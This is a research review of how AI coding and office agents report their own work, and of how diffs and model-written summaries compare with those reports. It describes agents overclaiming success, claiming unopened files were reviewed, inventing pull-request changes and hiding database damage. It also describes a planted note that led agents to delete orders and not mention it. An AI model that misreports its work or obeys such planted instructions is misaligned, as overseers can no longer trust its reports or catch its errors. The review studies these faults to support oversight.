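By the end, these three models had lost an average of about 25% of document content, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. These figures are drops in a weighted score, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words changed. They were also measured after long chains of work, whereas the organiser made one request. After the first two edits, the same three models had lost about 5%.

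Most round trips left the document almost intact, but a few lowered its score by ten points or more, and those few account for about 80% of the total loss. A user who found nothing wrong in the first results could easily have stopped checking before a bad one arrived. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly left it in place but wrong. A wrong date in the budget is harder to notice than a deleted supplier, which makes the budget a row shorter.

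In the main experiment the models rewrote whole documents, so they could alter anything in them. An agent with tools can change one cell and leave the rest alone. Laban and colleagues therefore gave four models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by six points on average. The researchers point out that their agent was not optimised, and the models often used the tools to write out files by hand. The test also excludes anything a short program can do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the organiser's request would have been among the easier ones.

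Newer models may do less damage. The final score rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. Nobody asked the models to describe their edits, so the scores measure damage to the documents but not how much of that damage a report would have mentioned.

### How much of the work a report mentions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' final messages with their action logs. It covers 5,115 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of recordings of programmers using coding agents on their own projects. On average, the final message mentioned 9.4% of the logged actions.

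The logged actions include reading files, searching and running commands as well as editing, so the reports didn't necessarily leave out 90% of the changes. If an agent reads 50 files, edits two others and mentions only the two edits, its report covers less than 4% of the actions but all of the changes.

The method of counting also keeps the figure low. It matches each claim in a report to at most one action, so "updated all six files" counts as mentioning only one edit. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Four claims can match at most 7% of 59 actions, however honest and careful the report is. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report covering every action would be as long as the log itself.

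How much of the log a report omits is a poor guide to whether programmers will later change or remove the agent's code. When they did, the reports had omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log than in other sessions.

### When the plan and the work part company

The context holds the agent's plan as well as its actions, and the plan is already in sentences. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether reports drift towards it. They reduced the plan, the log and the report of each session to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then compared the sequences by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the measure that a text diff uses to find unchanged words. Divergence is the share of the plan that does not appear in the log in the planned order:

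Divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

The drift score, which the paper calls repair, shows whether the report fits the plan better than it fits the log:

Repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / length of report

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, write to it and run a check. It reads twice, writes twice and never runs the check, but reports that it updated the file and checked it. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1/3. Both steps in the report appear in the plan and only one appears in the log, so repair is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5. "Checked the deposit dates" could likewise describe a check that the agent planned but never ran.

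The median repair score was zero across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, so reports in general did not favour the plan. But the score rose as the work diverged from the plan (rank correlation 0.55), and when agents had strayed furthest from their plans, most reports resembled the plan more than the work.

Part of that rise follows from the arithmetic. At zero divergence, the log contains the whole plan in order, including everything the report shares with the plan, so the repair score can't be positive. It can be positive only as divergence grows. But the formula doesn't force scores above zero at high divergence, so the lean towards abandoned plans still needs an explanation. One mundane possibility is that the software sorted plans and reports into action types by their wording, but sorted the log by tool names and commands. If an agent planned to "check" a file, ran a command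 to do it and reported that it had "checked" the file, the plan and the report could share a label that the log lacked.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also examined individual claims by hand. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, although the log contained no command that would run a test. In another, the agent reported creating a numbered pull request (a proposed code change) but had only inspected existing material. The researchers draw no conclusion about how common such claims are, because the language model they used to check claims agreed poorly with people.

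### Claims that the records don't support

Yang and colleagues used human annotators to estimate how often agents' reports contain false or unsupported claims. They sampled SWE-chat sessions at random, took one report from each and compared its claims with the preceding conversation and tool records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. A missing test alone did not count against a claim.

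That figure is a share of reports, and most reports make several claims. Of the 162 reports, 62 had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more, for a total of at least 319 unfaithful claims. The researchers could determine whether 2,356 claims were faithful in the 409 reports on which they tested an automatic detector. The share of individual claims that were unfaithful is therefore probably closer to one in seven than one in three.

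To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues sorted a separate set of 339 claims into four categories. A user had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category. The last column gives an invented equivalent for the budget.

| Category | Share | Case from the study | Equivalent in the budget |
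|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported that all changes were in place, but some controls on the page still had their old form | "All costs are up to date", when only catering's cost is |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks, but the folder held 10 | "Moved three suppliers", when all five moved |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for silent audio without isolating it as the cause | "The total was wrong because of the sort", with no test of that |
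| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent placed a fix in a pull request that had merged over an hour before the fix existed | "The version you emailed has the new cost", when that email went out earlier |

Agents had often done real work in these cases. In the first, the agent had edited a form and the program had built successfully. A diff would have shown the edited form and, to a reader who knew where to look, that the other controls hadn't changed. It would also have exposed the wrong task count immediately. It would have helped little with the silent audio, because a diff records edits, not the causes of faults.

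The shares cover only errors that a programmer noticed and an agent conceded, so they probably underrepresent errors that are hard to notice. The study checks only the claims a report makes, so it doesn't count omissions. A report that left out a swapped date but got everything else right would count as faithful.

### Descriptions attached to proposed changes

Pull requests are a closer parallel to the organiser's message, because each one pairs a description with a set of changes that anyone can check it against. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and classed the descriptions of 406 (1.7%) as highly inconsistent with the code changes.

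They identified these with a formula:

Score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part of the score checks whether the length of the description suits the size of the change. The file part checks whether the pull request changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. The last part checks whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A pull request that scores below 0.61 counts as highly inconsistent.

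A description can do well on all of this and still be wrong. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and the formula found only 54.8% of those they labelled clearly misaligned. It also treats partly misaligned descriptions as acceptable. The 1.7% is therefore best read as the rate of more blatant cases. It ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

The researchers then classified 432 pull requests that they had judged partly or wholly misaligned. In 45.4% of them, the main fault was an invented change, which they call a phantom change. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the work, a form of omission, and 18.8% had placeholder or incomplete text. These percentages are shares of the faulty descriptions, not of all the agents' pull requests.

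Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look out for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". This suggests that some descriptions were written before the work and never replaced. If the agent never finished, a plan left in the description would read as a list of invented changes.

### High similarity scores

In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion from the same public dataset, finding that agents' descriptions are generally coherent with the code. They measured how close each description was to its diff using embeddings, a language model's numerical representations of meaning. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, descriptions of 24,014 merged pull requests from agents averaged 0.94, slightly above the 0.93 for pull requests from people.

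The conclusion depends on whether a high score means a description is accurate. Gong and colleagues tried using embeddings from a different model to detect inconsistent descriptions. The method flagged 60% of all pull requests. On the hand-labelled set, it caught 78.6% of the misaligned descriptions, but only 8.3% of those it flagged were misaligned. Its F1 score, which combines these two percentages and would be 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.150, compared with 0.630 for their simple formula.

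Embeddings do badly at this because they mostly capture what a text is about. "The printer's deposit moved from 3 May to 5 March" and "The printer's deposit moved from 5 March to 3 May" use the same words and have the same subject, so they would probably get almost identical embeddings, even though one of them is false. The scores in Ogenrwot and Businge also fall in a narrow range. Half of the agents' pull requests score between 0.91 and 0.96, and even the worst match scores 0.72. Without scores for descriptions paired with the wrong diffs, it is hard to judge how good 0.94 is.

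Their sample also leaves out pull requests that the projects rejected. Gong and colleagues found that projects accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the rest, so a sample of merged ones excludes most of the worst descriptions. The similarity result is good evidence that agents' descriptions are on topic, about as much as people's are, but it provides little evidence about whether the details are right.

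### Reports after damage to a database

The evidence closest to office records comes from databases. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave agents routine jobs in an invented shop's database, such as clearing out test data or freeing disk space. Software compared the database before and after each run, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's report.

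In 739 runs of the main experiment, the agent did some damage, such as deleting protected rows or changing something outside its task. It wrote no report in 123 of those runs, almost always because it had used up its limit of 15 steps. An automatic check flagged 49 of the 616 reports it did write for omitting or denying the damage. The researchers read all 49 and found that 23 were accurate, so at least 26 of the 616 reports (4.2%) were inaccurate.

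The true number could be much higher. The check passed any report that named a changed object, unless the report claimed that nothing had changed, and nobody reread the reports that passed. "I tidied the orders table" would pass even if the agent had deleted half the orders. The agents ran on small open models, mostly with 8 to 12 billion parameters, on a single laptop. Commercial agents might run out of steps less often or write better reports, but the study did not test any.

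Missing reports were nearly five times as common as reports the researchers confirmed as bad. This favours computed diffs even when an agent's reports are honest and accurate, because software can compare two states even if the agent stops halfway. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to diff the state rather than trust the agent's report when deciding what to restore.

The data in the experiment also included a customer-support note with an instruction for automated assistants to delete all cancelled orders and not mention it. On the four databases that use SQL in the usual way, agents that had read the note deleted the orders 35% to 48% of the time. That figure counts deletions whether or not the agent reported them. Even so, a stranger who can write in a file that the agent reads may be able to influence the agent's report as well as its work.

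### Claims to have read everything

A process claim such as "checked the deposit dates" needs a different kind of test, because reading a file doesn't change it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files, then used the action logs to see which files the agents had opened. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks, including an audit of a billing service and a plan based on a software team's list of pending work. They ran it on 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

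In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. A single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. Of these incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report. In 52.8% the agent claimed a full review, and in the others it didn't disclose the unread files. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for one version of GPT-5.6.

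The researchers planted defects in the files to test whether the gaps mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Falsely claiming to have checked something is therefore a practical problem, because the reader has less reason to check the material that the agent skipped.

These percentages come from deliberately demanding tasks. The researchers used large collections of connected files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. An agent with only one small budget to read would have much less reason to skip any of it. The results also concern reading, so they don't show how often agents misreport changes.

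### Why the rates differ so much

| Source | Unit | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Logged action, including reading | No claim in the report mentions it | 90.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Report on a coding session | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.24% |
| Gong and colleagues | Pull request | Score below 0.61 | 1.7% |
| Kaya and colleagues | Written report after damage | Misses or denies the change | At least 4.2% |
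| Smyth and colleagues | Run that left files unread | Claims a full review or hides the gap | 80.4% |

The 90.6% and 37.24% figures come from the same collection of sessions, so differences in agent quality can't explain the gap. A short, accurate report on a long session scores well on whether its claims are true but badly on how many actions it mentions.

Much of the difference between 37.24% and 1.7% comes from how thoroughly the researchers checked. Yang and colleagues had people trace each claim back to the records. The formula for pull requests does not measure whether an edit works, although overstated success was by far the most common fault in the claims sorted by hand. A session report also contains more that could be wrong than a description of a code change, because it often covers tests, causes and results as well.

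The two remaining studies start from runs in which something had already gone wrong. Most of the 8,244 runs in the main database experiment did no damage that an agent could have hidden in its report. In OverclaimBench, the share of misleading reports falls from 80.4% to about 55% when complete reviews are included.

None of these five studies measured coverage, the share of computed changes that a report mentions. The 22.0% for understated scope comes closest, but it counts faulty descriptions rather than missing changes. An organiser therefore can't learn from these studies what share of changes the next message will leave out.

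### Training that rewards apparent success

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another language model. Suppose two attempts each correct nine prices out of ten, but the model writes in one report that it missed a price and in the other that it corrected all ten. A grader that checks the file gives both attempts the same score, but one that relies on the reports gives the attempt with the false report a higher score, and training then makes similar reports more likely.

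Smyth and colleagues suggest that overclaiming may come from how models are graded in training, though they didn't test this. They cite OpenAI's explanation that o3, one of its earlier models, made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs in OverclaimBench. The remedy may have helped, but there was no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison.

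The problem can arise even when the grader is hard to fool. If the training tasks are so easy that the model always finishes them, doing the work and claiming to have done it always earn the same reward. Training then doesn't teach the model to distinguish between the two when it is later given a long, tedious job.

Developers discuss the behaviour in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests and known faults. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents that do part of a job, without verifying them. In that case the user receives a self-report based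 on other self-reports. The cards show that developers know about the problem, but they don't establish that training caused it.

Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the report separately from the work. They propose comparing overstated, accurate and overcautious reports of the same work. They include the overcautious report because a grader that penalises only false claims can teach an agent to claim less. The organiser could then see fewer misdescriptions but more omissions, which are harder to catch.

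Better incentives might have stopped the agent from claiming that it had checked the deposit dates. But if the printer's new date never reached the agent's context, the agent still couldn't have reported it without opening the saved budget and comparing its date column with the original.

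## Summaries a model writes from two versions or from a diff

A product can get around gaps in an agent's context by having a language model summarize the changes from the budget itself, rather than asking the agent to report its own edits. The model can compare the original and saved versions, in which case it has to find the changes as well as describe them. Alternatively, software can compute the diff first, so the model only has to select, group and describe the entries.

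### Finding a change and wording it

*DIFFQG* (Cole, Jain and colleagues, 2023) scores detecting a change separately from writing about it. Its dataset pairs Wikipedia passages with versions from a year later. For a given phrase in the newer passage, a system first decides whether the passage contains new information about it. If so, the system writes a question that only the newer passage answers, or that the two passages answer differently. The score for the whole system is zero on any example where the first step is wrong, even if the question is well worded.

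Finding every altered word is straightforward, but finding only the altered facts is harder. The annotators skipped nearly 75% of the candidate examples, partly because they couldn't tell whether an edit had added information to a phrase. Wording leaves more room for choice. In a check of fifty questions, a second annotator would have written an equivalent question about 85% of the time.

Giving the model a diff mainly helps with deletions. If the agent had deleted the Insurance row, the diff would have an entry for it. The model could still leave that entry out of the summary, but it wouldn't have to detect the missing row itself. The model also inherits any faults in the diff, such as incorrectly matched rows.

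Other errors can occur with either input. Suppose a model receives c1 to c4 and writes: "Updated the budget for higher catering costs, put the suppliers in order of cost, and corrected the total and the printer's deposit date." This summary covers all four changes, but its emphasis is wrong because the two that most need attention come last. It also groups c3 and c4 as corrections, although one deleted a formula and the other introduced a wrong date. The word "corrected" implies that these changes were made because the old contents were wrong, a reason that is in neither entry.

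### Noticing what is missing

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find deletions themselves. They removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, then gave each model both versions and asked it to list the missing lines. The two versions and the instructions together averaged only about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

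*Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about a standard format for describing machine-learning tests, includes a rerun of AbsenceBench with a later model, Claude 4 Sonnet. The table shows its results below three from the original study, all as F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
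| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, in the rerun | 98.6 | 100.0 | 44.7 |

Added text was much easier to find than removed text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. The lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem or a program, which may explain part of the advantage. An agent's additions to a contract would usually blend in better.

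Fu and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate each piece of a text to the others. A deleted line leaves nothing in the new version for the model to attend to. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, performance rose by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. The markers also revealed the number and position of the gaps, which would help any reader, so the result doesn't prove that attention is the cause. It does suggest why a diff helps, since a diff also represents a deletion as text.

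Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. Fu and colleagues think that removing many lines tends to leave long gaps, which a model can fill by copying from the original until it reaches a surviving line. They think isolated gaps are harder because they keep interrupting the copying. If the same holds for office documents, a single deleted clause in a long contract would be among the harder cases.

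Claude 4 Sonnet made a different kind of error on code. It found 99.9% of the removed lines, but it listed about 13 lines per example when fewer than four were missing, so most of the lines it listed had not been removed. With a more generic prompt, it listed 26 lines per example, and its score fell to 23.4. A user with such a list would have to check every entry against the file.

The high scores on poems and numbers also took some supervision. In the first full run, the original prompt produced a combined score of 71.3 for all three kinds of text. The score rose to 96.1 after the researchers split the work into batches, checked that each batch had the right number of answers in the right order, and reran any that failed. A product could build in the same checks, but a user who pastes two versions into a chat window gets results closer to those of the first run. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from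 2025, and newer models may do better. An agent that can run code could also avoid the problem by running a diff program.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026) found that language models checking AI-written clinical notes also had trouble detecting missing information. The test compared the models' verdicts on a faulty note and on the same note without the fault, with a score of 0.5 equal to chance. Eight versions of the checker scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. When the note still restated the missing fact elsewhere, the best version scored only 0.53. A similar case would be a contract that has lost its payment clause but still refers to the payment terms in its introduction.

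### A vendor's test on a Word file

Litera, which sells document-comparison software to law firms, tested its product against the language model Fable 5.0 on one pair of Word documents, a 30 MB file. Litera's software flagged 157 changes. The model reported 57 in about ten seconds and classed 42 of them as substantive. According to Litera, it missed every change to the comments, skipped the images, misread a table and reported some changes that weren't real.

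The counts alone don't establish that the model missed 100 changes, because a model may describe several edits in one entry where comparison software lists each separately. Litera states that its own software was accurate but doesn't otherwise explain how it established the correct list. It also doesn't give the prompt or show what the model received. If the model received only the document's text, it couldn't have found changes to images or comments. Those omissions would still matter to a lawyer who relied on the result, but the fault would be in how the file was given to the model.

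Litera also compared its software with Gemini 3, Claude 4.5 Opus and ChatGPT 5.2 in its *Benchmark Report*, another vendor test. AbsenceBench is independent, but it uses plain lines of text, without the comments, fields and images that much of Litera's argument is about.

Litera's comparison software computes the changes, and its legal assistant, Lito, then uses language models to classify them and add information about legal risk.

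### GPT-4 with a complete list of edits

A model given a complete list of edits may still write an incomplete summary. In *Re3*, Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2024) gave GPT-4 every sentence edit between two versions of a research paper, along with the title of the section each edit was in and human-assigned labels for its type and purpose. The test covered 42 papers with an average of 33 edits each. Annotators also wrote summaries of the same revisions. The researchers then linked each summary sentence to the edits it described, where they could.

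| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that the summary mentions | 98.82% | 79.09% |
| Sentences that refer accurately to real edits | 100% | 95.96% |
| Sentences specific enough to match to particular edits | 95.56% | 89.82% |
| Average edits per sentence | 1.74 | 2.36 |
| Average length | 346 words | 309 words |

GPT-4 would have left out about seven edits in a paper with 33. Its summaries averaged 16 sentences, and 4% of sentences were inaccurate, or about two for every three summaries. People mentioned 25% more of the edits in 12% more words, so length explains only part of the difference in coverage. The human figures may slightly overstate how well people did, because annotators both wrote those summaries and linked them to the edits.

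People always summarised the paper section by section, while GPT-4 organised 72.5% of its summaries by type of edit, usually starting with additions and deletions. Sorting by type is easy when every edit already has a label, but it can separate related changes. If an agent replaces a payment clause in a contract by deleting it and adding a new one elsewhere, the summary may describe the deletion and the addition several sentences apart.

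The percentages from Ruan and colleagues are a poor guide to current models. GPT-4, the only model they tried on the full task, is now several generations old, and they gave it no examples to follow. Their result does show that a model can leave out changes when it words the summary, even if it has been given all of them. A template for each entry would have covered all 33 edits.

### Grouping edits by theme

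In *A Tale of Two Revisions*, Santosh, Modani and Saxena (2024) asked models to organise edits by shared theme, so that a reader gets an overview of a revision instead of a list. They also collected human-written summaries of this kind to compare with the models' summaries. They report that three techniques they proposed made the models better at the task. The first presents the two documents together with their edits in diff format. The second has the model describe each edit separately before it groups the descriptions. The third, for long documents, sorts the edits into clusters, summarises each cluster and merges the summaries.

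Describing each edit first gives the model a narrower task at each step and produces a sentence about each edit, which someone could inspect. But if the first step describes c3 as "total updated to 14,750", the second step receives no information that a formula was removed. Similarly, if clustering separates c1 from c3, the model that summarises c3 is given the rise in the total but not the catering cost that explains it.

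There may also be no single correct way to group changes. Raj, Tandon and colleagues (2026), in *ComBeautify*, looked at how programmers categorise their commits, the batches of changes they save. Among commits in five popular categories that updated dependencies (the outside components a program uses), programmers had filed about two-thirds under "chore" (routine upkeep) and a quarter under "fix". Because projects have their own conventions, ComBeautify learns them from each project's history. An office might likewise have its own convention for whether a changed deposit date belongs under payments or scheduling.

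ComBeautify also works in two steps. One model summarises the diff, and other models write the final description from that summary. The diffs averaged 20,324 characters and the summaries 688, a roughly thirtyfold reduction. The first model is prompted to keep any important context and leave out redundant information, so what counts as important depends on the model. The later models can't use anything it leaves out.

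*WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that format Word documents. The researchers produced its plain-language instructions from computed differences, which left less for the model to work out. Software translated Word's internal codes into readable terms, such as fill type 3 into "Gradient". GPT-5.5 then put all the differences into sentences, and a second pass made them more concise. After human checks, the researchers kept 280 of 312 test items (89.7%). The 32 removed items don't give an error rate for the wording, because the checkers could reject an item for other faults and the researchers revised some items instead of removing them. A model that receives "Gradient" doesn't have to know what 3 means, and software could translate a spreadsheet's date codes in the same way.

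### How often descriptions of code changes are wrong

Commit messages provide the clearest error rates for text that a model writes from a diff. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, trained three models to write commit messages and had each describe the same 268 changes. Two annotators sorted the messages into the categories below. A message counted as a hallucination if it contradicted the diff or itself, merely copied its input, or did not serve the purpose of a commit message.

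| Annotators' judgement | CCT5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the developer's message | 11.2% | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Different, but informative and plausible | 48.1% | 42.5% | 44.4% |
| Too generic to be informative | 15.7% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Unsure without knowledge of the project | 5.6% | 16.4% | 15.3% |
| Hallucination | 19.5% | 21.6% | 14.2% |

Most of the hallucinations contradicted the diff. In one case, a change added support for versions of a protocol below 3, but the message described a fix for version 3. The number 3 was in the diff, next to a "less than" sign. Such an error looks precise, and a reader who checked only whether the number appeared in the file would miss it.

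The categories don't measure coverage, so a model with a low hallucination rate could still omit many changes. CCT5's messages shared the most wording with the developers' own, yet it hallucinated more often than Qwen 2.5, so similarity to human messages doesn't reliably indicate accuracy either.

The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Liu and colleagues left out commercial models because of their cost, so the study can't show how many fewer mistakes current ones might make. The judgements were also difficult. The two annotators agreed only modestly in their pilot rounds and settled their differences by discussion.

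The same three models did much worse at writing code reviews, with hallucinations in 43% to 47% of comments. Liu and colleagues note that identifying a problem and suggesting an improvement, as a reviewer must, requires going beyond what is directly visible in the change. A model asked to explain why an agent changed a budget also has to go beyond the visible change.

### Why a diff rarely gives the reason

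The entry for c1 would look the same whether the caterer raised its prices, the organiser invited more guests or the old figure was a typing error. A model can give the most likely explanation, but the diff would not show whether it is right.

People can often recognise the general purpose of an edit from the text alone. In Re3, trained annotators labelled edits as changes to grammar, clarity, facts, claims or something else, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Llama 2, an older model, chose the correct label 70% of the time. But c1 and c4 would both count as changes to facts, and a label that broad doesn't show why either fact changed or whether the new one is true.

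The overall purpose of a commit can be hard to infer from its individual changes. *CAMGen* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commit that let a program store data in folders named by a particular convention, called Hive-style partitioning. The commit changed settings, file paths and tests, and renamed some options. One model received the diff and information about which parts of the program depended on each other, and wrote "Refactor partition config options and fix instant write logic". "Refactor" means to reorganise code without changing what it does, so the message left out the new feature. With examples of similar past changes, the message was again about refactoring and a fix.

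CAMGen first identifies the parts of the program central to the change. It then finds other code that serves the same function, even in distant files, and gives that code to the model along with the diff, the dependencies and the past examples. In the Hive case, the added context about function led to a message that began with the new feature. Xiong and colleagues report that human evaluators found CAMGen's messages more complete and clearer about the reasons for changes. However, a clear explanation can still differ from the developer's actual reason, particularly when a model inferred it from surrounding code.

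For an office file, the most useful context is often the user's request. The request explains changes c1 and c2 in the budget but not c3 or c4, and a model that receives it with the diff could point this out. The model could also wrongly present all four changes as requested, for instance by describing the new deposit date as part of "updating the budget". An email from the printer might show whether the date was right, but only if the product gave the model access to it.

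Sometimes the reason for a change is recorded only in the developer's original message, so ComBeautify combines that message with its summary of the diff. In one example, the developer had written that some items were no longer needed "since the copy is done directly from the server directory", along with an apology and a remark about needing more sleep. ComBeautify turned this into "chore: remove httpd.exp from DISTCLEAN_TARGETS", which describes the change exactly but omits the reason. The format ComBeautify follows has an optional section where the reason could go, but ComBeautify doesn't write it.

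## What readers without technical training understand and miss

An account of the changes helps the organiser only if it leads them to notice the wrong deposit date. The account has to include the date, the organiser has to read that part, and the organiser has to recognise that 5 March is wrong. The chances multiply:

Chance of catching an error = chance that the account includes it × chance that the reader reads that part × chance that the reader recognises it as an error

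Each chance is the chance that a step happens if the earlier steps have happened. For c4, the first chance is 0 with the agent's message and 1 with the diff, but people may not read the whole diff.

In an invented example, a diff has 900 entries, and the organiser reads one in ten and would recognise half the errors among those. The chance of catching any particular error is the share of changes listed, times the share of entries read, times the share of errors recognised. That is 1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. If a summary mentions 80% of the changes and the organiser reads all of it, the chance is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5, or 40%. If the diff has only four entries, the organiser would probably read them all, and the chance would be 50%. The 40% figure is too high, because it assumes that the summary mentions errors as often as other changes. The agent's message left out a change that nobody had requested,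 and such changes are more likely than most to be mistakes.

### What each form demands

This table compares what the organiser would need in order to catch the wrong date with each form of report.

| Form | Notation to learn | Items to read | What catching the wrong date takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's message | None | 4 claims | Opening the budget, because the message doesn't mention the change |
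| Diff by cell position | Cell addresses, formulas | 16 entries | Working out that the rows moved, pairing Printing's two dates, and knowing the right one |
| Diff by supplier name | Formulas | 4 entries | Knowing that the deposit is due on 3 May |
| Template sentences | None | 4 sentences | Knowing that the deposit is due on 3 May |

The organiser cannot learn when the deposit is due from templates or better alignment. A programmer who reads diffs every day would have no advantage here and would probably do worse, because the organiser arranged the payment.

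The deleted formula, c3, calls for technical knowledge instead, which the template sentence supplies by stating the consequence.

### Marketing and sales staff reading plain accounts

The closest evidence on office workers concerns data analysis. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. A language model wrote and ran code to answer eight questions about a television company's sales, then described its methods and results in plain language. The participants saw the description but not the code, and listed any shortcomings they could find.

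The researchers checked every description against the code and corrected it where necessary, so an inaccurate description couldn't explain a missed flaw. To make participants read carefully, they first had them restate the method in their own words. They also highlighted a note warning that the AI often made mistakes, and paid the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of the $8 everyone received. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), a study of students using AI feedback on their writing, reproduces a typical, milder warning that AI content "can include mistakes".

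Even so, the participants did not find any flaw consistently, and each of them missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. One question was how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the model had tested only $1,000. Only five of the ten participants noticed, although this takes no training in statistics. Most also did not object when an explanation of sudden sales peaks left out holidays, which marketing staff could be expected to think of.

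Participants objected more often to something the description said than to something it left out. Readers may therefore miss omissions in a summary, because they have to think of the missing item unprompted. AbsenceBench showed that language models have the same difficulty with deleted lines.

Virk and Liu then recruited 18 people for a second survey with new answers from the model. This time they listed each method as numbered steps, and for half the tasks they added two alternatives to each step. Eight of nine people noticed the single-price flaw when they saw only the steps, but only four of nine did when they also saw alternatives. The alternatives were often too technical for participants to judge, yet on four of the eight tasks the people who saw them found the most flaws. With nine people in each comparison, the benefit of listing steps is plausible but far from established.

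Virk and Liu's participants were judging methods, which is harder than judging a changed date. Some wanted concrete figures or charts instead of statistical measures, and a chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". The same people might do better with a diff of a budget, which shows concrete old and new values, but Virk and Liu did not test this.

### Professionals who stop reading

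Most research on how people check agents' work involves software professionals. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent on an office-like task. The agent had to write a script that found an Excel file with a "dashboard" sheet, copied values between columns and produced a new workbook. The engineers paid close attention to the plan but paid less attention as the agent worked. Two looked around the room while text filled the screen, and another made the remark that gave the paper its title.

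Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions (named blocks of code) the script contained, and only two could explain the first one. They had judged the work mainly by the finished workbook. One engineer found inconsistencies in it and gave the agent clearer instructions until the result was right. Catalan and colleagues measured attention and recall, not how many planted errors people found, and someone can forget the number of functions without having missed a fault. Still, most of these engineers were satisfied with a workbook that looked right, as the organiser's budget does.

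Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. Some read every line of a diff, especially when the code belonged to a larger system. Many took shortcuts by treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, relying on passing tests, or skimming its summary of changes. One developer compared that summary with the agent's stated reasons and concluded that it "did the right thing based on what it said". This checks only whether the agent's statements agree with each other, so the organiser could do the same with the message about the budget and find nothing wrong.

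Developers also trusted agents more when they knew less. One released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that it "looked legit". An organiser who has never written a formula might likewise trust c3 because it looks right.

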